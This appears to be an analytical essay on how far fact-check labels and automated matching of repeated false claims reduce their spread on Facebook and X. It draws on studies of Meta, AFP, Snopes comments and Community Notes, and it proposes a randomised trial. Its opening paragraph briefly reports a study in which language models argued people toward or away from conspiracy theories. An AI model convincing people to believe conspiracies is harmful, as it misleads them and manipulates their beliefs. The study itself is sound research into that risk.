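People's willingness to share a claim does not always follow their belief in it. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), 1,272 people talked to one of four recent models, which argued either for or against a conspiracy theory. Arguing against the theory reduced people's willingness to share it on average, even when it did not reduce their belief. Martel (2023) found that distrust of fact-checkers weakened the effect of warning labels on belief, but found no evidence that it weakened their effect on willingness to share. A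 fact-check might therefore slow a rumour more than its effect on belief suggests.

A 25% fall in stated willingness to share could mean a larger or smaller fall in real posts. Altay and colleagues point out that most social media users rarely share news or politics, and that asking people to judge accuracy makes them more careful about what they would share.

Meta's data on real behaviour, reported by Maldita (2024), a member of Meta's fact-checking programme, show that 37% of European Facebook users who are about to share a post decide not to when they see a fact-checker's warning. Some people would abandon a post if any extra screen appeared. If 10% would do so, the warning itself would account for 27 of the 37 points. The figure also leaves out people who saw the label earlier and never tried to share the post. Without a comparison group, it could therefore overstate or understate the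 warning's effect.

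## Whether matching slows the spread of false claims

In Martel and Rand's experiments, warning labels made people about a quarter less willing to share false headlines. On a platform, a label doesn't affect people who saw the post before the label appeared. To slow a false claim, a system has to find the posts that repeat it while many people have yet to see them.

### From one reader to all views

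The share of all views that labels prevent is the product of four shares:

views prevented = covered × matched × still to come × cut

"Covered" is the share of false posts whose claim has a fact-check in the index, and "matched" is the share of covered posts that the system finds and labels. "Still to come" is the share of a post's views that would come after the label appears, and "cut" is the share of those later views that the label prevents.

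Suppose 1,000 false posts would each get 1,000 views without labels, or a million in total. If the index covers 20% of the posts and the system matches 80% of those, 160 posts get a label. If 40% of their views come after the labels appear, the labels can affect 64,000 views. If the labels halve that number, they prevent 32,000 views, or 3.2% of the million.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

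| Assumption | Covered | Matched | Still to come | Cut | Views prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 20% | 80% | 40% | 50% | 3.2% |
| Every false claim has a fact-check | 100% | 80% | 40% | 50% | 16% |
| Labels appear as soon as someone posts | 20% | 80% | 100% | 50% | 8% |
| The system finds every match | 20% | 100% | 40% | 50% | 4% |
| Only near-identical copies get a label | 20% | 20% | 40% | 50% | 0.8% |
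| Labels arrive when few views remain | 20% | 80% | 2% | 50% | 0.2% |

In the starting example, coverage matters most because it has the most room to improve, while perfect matching would add less than one percentage point. If the system labels only near-identical copies, better matching could increase the effect fivefold, as could full coverage. If only 2% of views are still to come, speed matters more than the other three factors combined.

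The formula leaves out chains of sharing, which can make a label more effective. If 100 people share a post and each share leads to 0.8 further shares on average, the total is 100 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 500 shares. If a label makes later readers a quarter less likely to share, each share leads to only 0.6 more, and the total falls by half, to 250. But many views come from the author's followers or the platform's recommendations, and a label prevents few of those unless the platform also shows the post to fewer people.

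### Old rumours give matching a head start

A post on X takes a median of 79.5 minutes to collect half of its views, according to a figure cited by Chuai, Tian and colleagues (2023) in *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*

Fact-checks often appear hours or days after the false claims they address. *Hoaxy* (2016), which presented a tool for tracking false stories and their fact-checks on social media, found that the fact-checks typically lagged the stories by about 13 hours. *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (2024) found a median delay of three days between the peak of a false narrative on X and the publication of a fact-check. Fact-checkers also seemed to choose narratives more by how feasible they were to check than by how much attention they received.

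Once a fact-check of a claim exists, a matching system can label each new copy of the claim within seconds, before the copy has had most of its views. Matching can't shorten the wait for that first fact-check, so it helps most when a rumour returns after being checked.

Suppose a rumour gets a million views in its first week and another million when it returns a year later. The fact-check appears after the first 900,000 views. If the system matches 80% of the posts and labels halve their later views, it prevents 40,000 views in the first week and 400,000 when the rumour returns.

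Such returns are common enough to matter, since about a tenth of the fact-checks collected by Quelle and colleagues examined a repeated claim.

### Snopes links under Facebook rumours

Long before software matched rumours to fact-checks at scale, some Facebook users did it by hand, posting links to Snopes articles in the comments when they recognised a rumour. For *Rumor Cascades*, Friggeri, Adamic and colleagues (2014) collected 249,035 such comments from July and August 2013. They used these comments to identify 16,672 photo cascades (an original photo and everything shared from it), with about 62 million shares in total.

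People who had shared a false rumour were 4.4 times as likely to delete it if someone had posted a Snopes link under it. Further sharing dipped briefly when the link was posted, but there was little long-term effect. Of the further shares of false rumours, 51.9% came after the first Snopes comment.

Comments linking to Snopes arrived early enough to affect later sharing, since about half of the sharing was still to come. The median time from a share to its first Snopes link was 1.3 hours. But each link appeared under only one person's share, where other comments could bury it, and most shares never received one. One photo, which promised money because the month had five Fridays, five Saturdays and five Sundays, had almost 1.26 million shares, and 908 of its 174,728 comments linked to Snopes. A platform, by contrast, can label every copy so that people see the label before they share.

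Older text versions of the same rumour kept returning with the month changed, but they repeated the false claim that such a month occurs only once every 823 years. A system could have used that claim to recognise new versions.

Friggeri and colleagues warn that other differences could explain part of the results. Someone whose friends post Snopes links may have more sceptical friends, and may delete the rumour because of an argument rather than the fact-check. The researchers compared shares of the same rumour to reduce this problem but could not remove it. Their sample also favours large cascades, which had more chances to attract a Snopes link.

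### Stories that AFP checked, and stories it left

A later study of Facebook has a better comparison group. For *Fact-Checking and Misinformation* (2025), Cagé, Gallo and colleagues worked with AFP from December 2021 to June 2023 and recorded the stories its fact-checkers proposed at daily editorial meetings. AFP checked some of these stories but not others that looked similar. According to Indicator, one of the researchers worked as a fact-checker on AFP's French team and collected data on 944 false narratives.

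The researchers compared how the circulation of checked and unchecked stories changed over time, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if posts about checked stories fell by 30% and posts about unchecked ones by 22%, they would attribute the difference of 8 percentage points to the fact-checks. In the study, fact-checking reduced circulation by about 8%, and the whole effect came from stories rated "False". People also deleted more than twice as many posts about a story after its fact-check appeared, and those who had posted about a checked story became less likely to share misinformation later.

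Every checked story has a fact-check, so coverage is 100%. Under the other assumptions in the starting example, the predicted reduction would be 16%, but the measured reduction is 8%. If views of fact-checked posts also fell by 8%, and 20% of false posts had a fact-check, the programme would prevent 1.6% of all views of false posts.

The comparison is imperfect because AFP sometimes left a story when it could not find definitive evidence or lacked the time, and a story that is hard to disprove may spread differently from an easy one. The 8% also combines the effects of everything that follows a "False" rating, including the label, the copying of that label to other posts, Meta's reduction of the posts' reach, and people deleting their own posts, so it does not show how much of the effect came from matching.

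### What Meta's figures leave out

Meta publishes figures on how widely it copies labels. Meta's *Report March 2025* (2025) covers the EU from July to December 2024.

| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-check articles used | Over 150,000 | Over 43,000 |
| Posts and other items labelled | Over 27 million | Over 1 million |
| Labelled items per article | About 180 | About 23 |
| Started shares that people abandoned after a warning | 47% | 46% |

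These figures show that matching greatly extends the reach of each fact-check, since no newsroom could rate 27 million items by hand. But they don't show how many people had already seen each item, how many copies the software missed, or how many views the labels prevented. Each label counts equally, however many people would later have seen the post.

Like the 37% that Meta reported earlier, the figures for abandoned shares have no comparison group. They also leave out everyone who shared the post before the label appeared. If 90% of shares came before the label, stopping 47% of the remaining 10% would prevent only 4.7% of all shares, even if the warning caused every cancellation.

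Meta's *Report September 2025* (2025) and its *Code of Conduct on Disinformation*, which covers the second half of 2025, are less informative than its earlier summaries because their headline figures don't include labelled items or abandoned shares. According to the second report, Facebook reduced the reach of over 7.2 million items in the European Economic Area as likely misinformation. Authors appealed over 120,000 of these decisions, and Meta restored 11,823 items. In most countries the median appeal took about 130 hours, or more than five days. By then a post has probably lost most of its audience, so wrong labels also need to be corrected quickly.

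Outsiders can't easily fill these gaps. Botan (2026), in *Accountability in name only*, examined how Meta, Google, Microsoft and TikTok cooperate with fact-checkers under the EU's code of practice, and concluded that the companies have largely not kept their promises of transparency. An analysis in the Columbia Journalism Review, from earlier in the programme, found that Facebook struggled to recognise similar content at scale. Readers can't tell from Meta's current figures whether Facebook has improved, because the figures count only the copies Meta found.

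### Community Notes on X

Community Notes on X work much like the notes on Meta's platforms. X publishes data on them, so researchers have studied their effects on spread in much more detail.

When X introduced Community Notes, it ran an experiment in which people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or repost misleading posts. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) estimated the effect on whole posts rather than on individuals in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*. They followed 40,078 posts from March to June 2023, of which 6,757 received a visible note.

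For each of these 6,757 posts, the researchers built a comparison from posts whose proposed notes never appeared. They weighted the comparison posts so that their combined history of views, replies, likes and reposts nearly matched that of the noted post up to the moment the note appeared. Any later difference is the estimated effect of the note. As a check, the researchers pretended that each note had appeared an hour earlier and found no effect during that hour.

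| Measure | Fall after the note appeared | Fall over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 46.1% | 11.6% |
| Likes | 44.1% | 13.3% |
| Replies | 21.9% | 6.9% |
| Views | 13.5% | 5.5% |

About 41% of views and 25% of reposts were still to come when the note appeared (the second figure divided by the first). The 40% in the starting example is therefore realistic for these posts, but the 50% cut in views is too high. With a cut of 13.5%, the example prevents 0.9% of all views instead of 3.2%. Meta's labels may have a larger effect, since Meta also reduces the reach of posts rated False.

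Notes also shortened the chains in which one person reposts from another, by more than the fall in reposts alone would explain. This suggests that notes influence people who come across a post through others more than they influence the author's own followers.

The effect depended heavily on speed. The next table divides the posts into four equal groups by how long the note took to appear.

| Time until the note appeared | Fall in later reposts | Fall in all reposts | Reposts still to come |
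|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% | 50% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% | 28% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% | 11% |
| Over 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% | 2% |

In the slowest group, later views rose by 13.6%, perhaps because the note drew attention to posts that people had stopped looking at. Slaughter and colleagues caution that the groups may differ in ways other than speed. Even so, the limit shown in the last column follows directly from how posts age and would apply to any kind of label.

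### Why the results on X seem to conflict

Chuai and colleagues found no evidence that introducing Community Notes reduced engagement with misleading posts. They studied 30,267 English posts from July 2021 to April 2023, before and after notes became visible to everyone in the United States in October 2022.

After October 2022, misleading posts with a helpful note received 35.5% fewer reposts than the trend in other misleading posts would predict. But the same test showed a 39.5% drop in reposts for posts that contributors had described as not misleading and that carried no visible note, so something else on the platform may have caused both declines.

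When the researchers compared the two groups directly, the misleading posts had fallen by about 17% more, but the difference was not statistically significant. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 41% to a rise of about 17%. That range includes the 11.6% reduction in all reposts that Slaughter and colleagues found, so the two studies don't contradict each other, though the first study could not reliably detect an effect of that size.

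The studies also measured different things. Chuai and colleagues had only each post's total reposts and likes, which combine activity from before and after the note appeared. Even after the worldwide launch, notes at the time took an average of 2.23 days to appear, and the fastest took 80 minutes. Studies that track reposts over time can isolate the activity after a note. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) did this with 237,677 cascades. Slaughter and colleagues cite related work by Chuai's team that estimated a 46–55% fall in reposts after a note, close to their own estimate.

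The evidence therefore suggests that a note greatly reduces reposts once it appears, but only slightly reduces a post's total reposts. Notes have become faster, but probably not fast enough. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of research on the system, cites a study of more than 2.2 million posts in which notes took 24.29 hours on average, while 99.3% of misleading posts had a reply debunking them within two hours. Somebody usually recognises a false post early, and most of the delay comes from writing a note and waiting for enough people to agree on it.

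### How notes differ from automated matching

If the index already holds a verdict, a matching system can attach it almost at once, without waiting for that agreement. The fastest group of notes is therefore probably the best guide to what matching could achieve. But readers may respond differently to a fact-checker's verdict than to a note that people with opposing views have approved.

Notes also tend to appear on popular posts, and those in the study by Slaughter and colleagues averaged 2.7 million views, while matching labels large numbers of copies, many with a tiny audience. Posts with few reposts before their note often gained slightly afterwards, so a label on an obscure copy could attract attention to it. A platform could avoid this by showing the label only once a copy starts to spread.

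X has since added a form of matching that automatically attaches an existing note to other posts containing the same image or link. Slaughter and colleagues expect this to reduce engagement considerably further, but they collected their data before the change and did not test it.

Notes also depend partly on past fact-checks. Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, analysed 664,000 English notes and found that at least 5% linked to a professional fact-check. The share was 7% among notes that contributors rated helpful and 1% among those rated unhelpful. Links to fact-checks were much more common when a post belonged to a wider narrative or conspiracy theory, which a short note can't easily refute without one.

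Borenstein and colleagues conclude that successful notes rely heavily on fact-checkers. That is stronger than their figures justify, since 93% of the helpful notes didn't link to a fact-check. Some writers may have read a fact-check without linking to it, but the figures don't show how many. They do suggest that a matching tool could help volunteers by finding relevant fact-checks while they write, which might save time on the claims that are hardest to refute.

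### A trial that would isolate matching

There seems to be no published study that isolates the matching step, for instance by copying labels to near-identical posts for some claims but not for others. The AFP study comes closest, but it compares stories that have a fact-check with stories that don't. A platform would have to take part in a decisive trial, because only it can attach the labels and count all the views. The trial could work like this:

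1. Collect every claim that fact-checkers rate False over several months, and group all fact-checks of the same claim. Exclude claims where a missing label could put people in danger.
2. For every claim, use the same software to find all posts that make it, including reworded ones.
3. Assign each claim at random to one of three groups. In the first, label only the posts that fact-checkers rated themselves. In the second, also label near-identical copies. In the third, also label posts that make the same claim in different words.
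4. Count the views and shares of all these posts, with and without labels, for at least a year so that some rumours have time to return.
5. Ask people who don't know the groups to read a random sample of posts, and record wrong labels and versions of the claim that the software missed.

Comparing the first two groups would measure the effect of copying labels, and comparing the second and third would measure the added effect of looser matching. The second group corresponds to Meta's current practice of labeling near-identical copies. If withholding those labels seemed unethical, Meta could drop the first group and still learn whether its matching rule is too strict.

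The trial should randomise claims rather than posts. A person who sees a label on one copy of a claim may decide not to share another copy that has none. If posts were randomised, those copies could fall into different groups. The label would then reduce sharing in both groups, and the trial would underestimate its effect. Researchers can also use total views per claim to check whether people switch to a wording that the software doesn't recognise.

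The platform should also measure the effect of labels separately from the effect of reduced reach. Within each group, it could label matched posts for every claim but reduce their reach for only a random half of the claims. Otherwise nobody could tell whether a drop in sharing happened because readers responded to the fact-check or because fewer people saw the post.

The trial would need many claims, because a few rumours get millions of views and most get very few. Researchers can reduce the influence of the largest by comparing the logarithms of the view counts. For an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the usual formula is:

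claims per group = 15.7 × s² ÷ d²

Here s is the standard deviation of the logarithms, and d is the expected difference between groups. If s is 1.5 and labels reduce views by 8%, as in the AFP study, d is 0.083 and each group needs about 5,100 claims. That is too many for one newsroom. Meta would have enough, even if several articles covered the same claim, because it used more than 150,000 fact-check articles on Facebook in the EU in six months.

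An easier study could compare posts just above and just below the similarity threshold that already decides which posts get a copied label. The two groups should be nearly the same, except that only the first has labels. Chuai and colleagues used this method with the score that a note needs to appear. The study would need access to similarity scores and view counts, but no change to the labels. However, it would measure the effect only on posts near the threshold, and it could not detect whether a label on one post reduces the spread of the same claim elsewhere.
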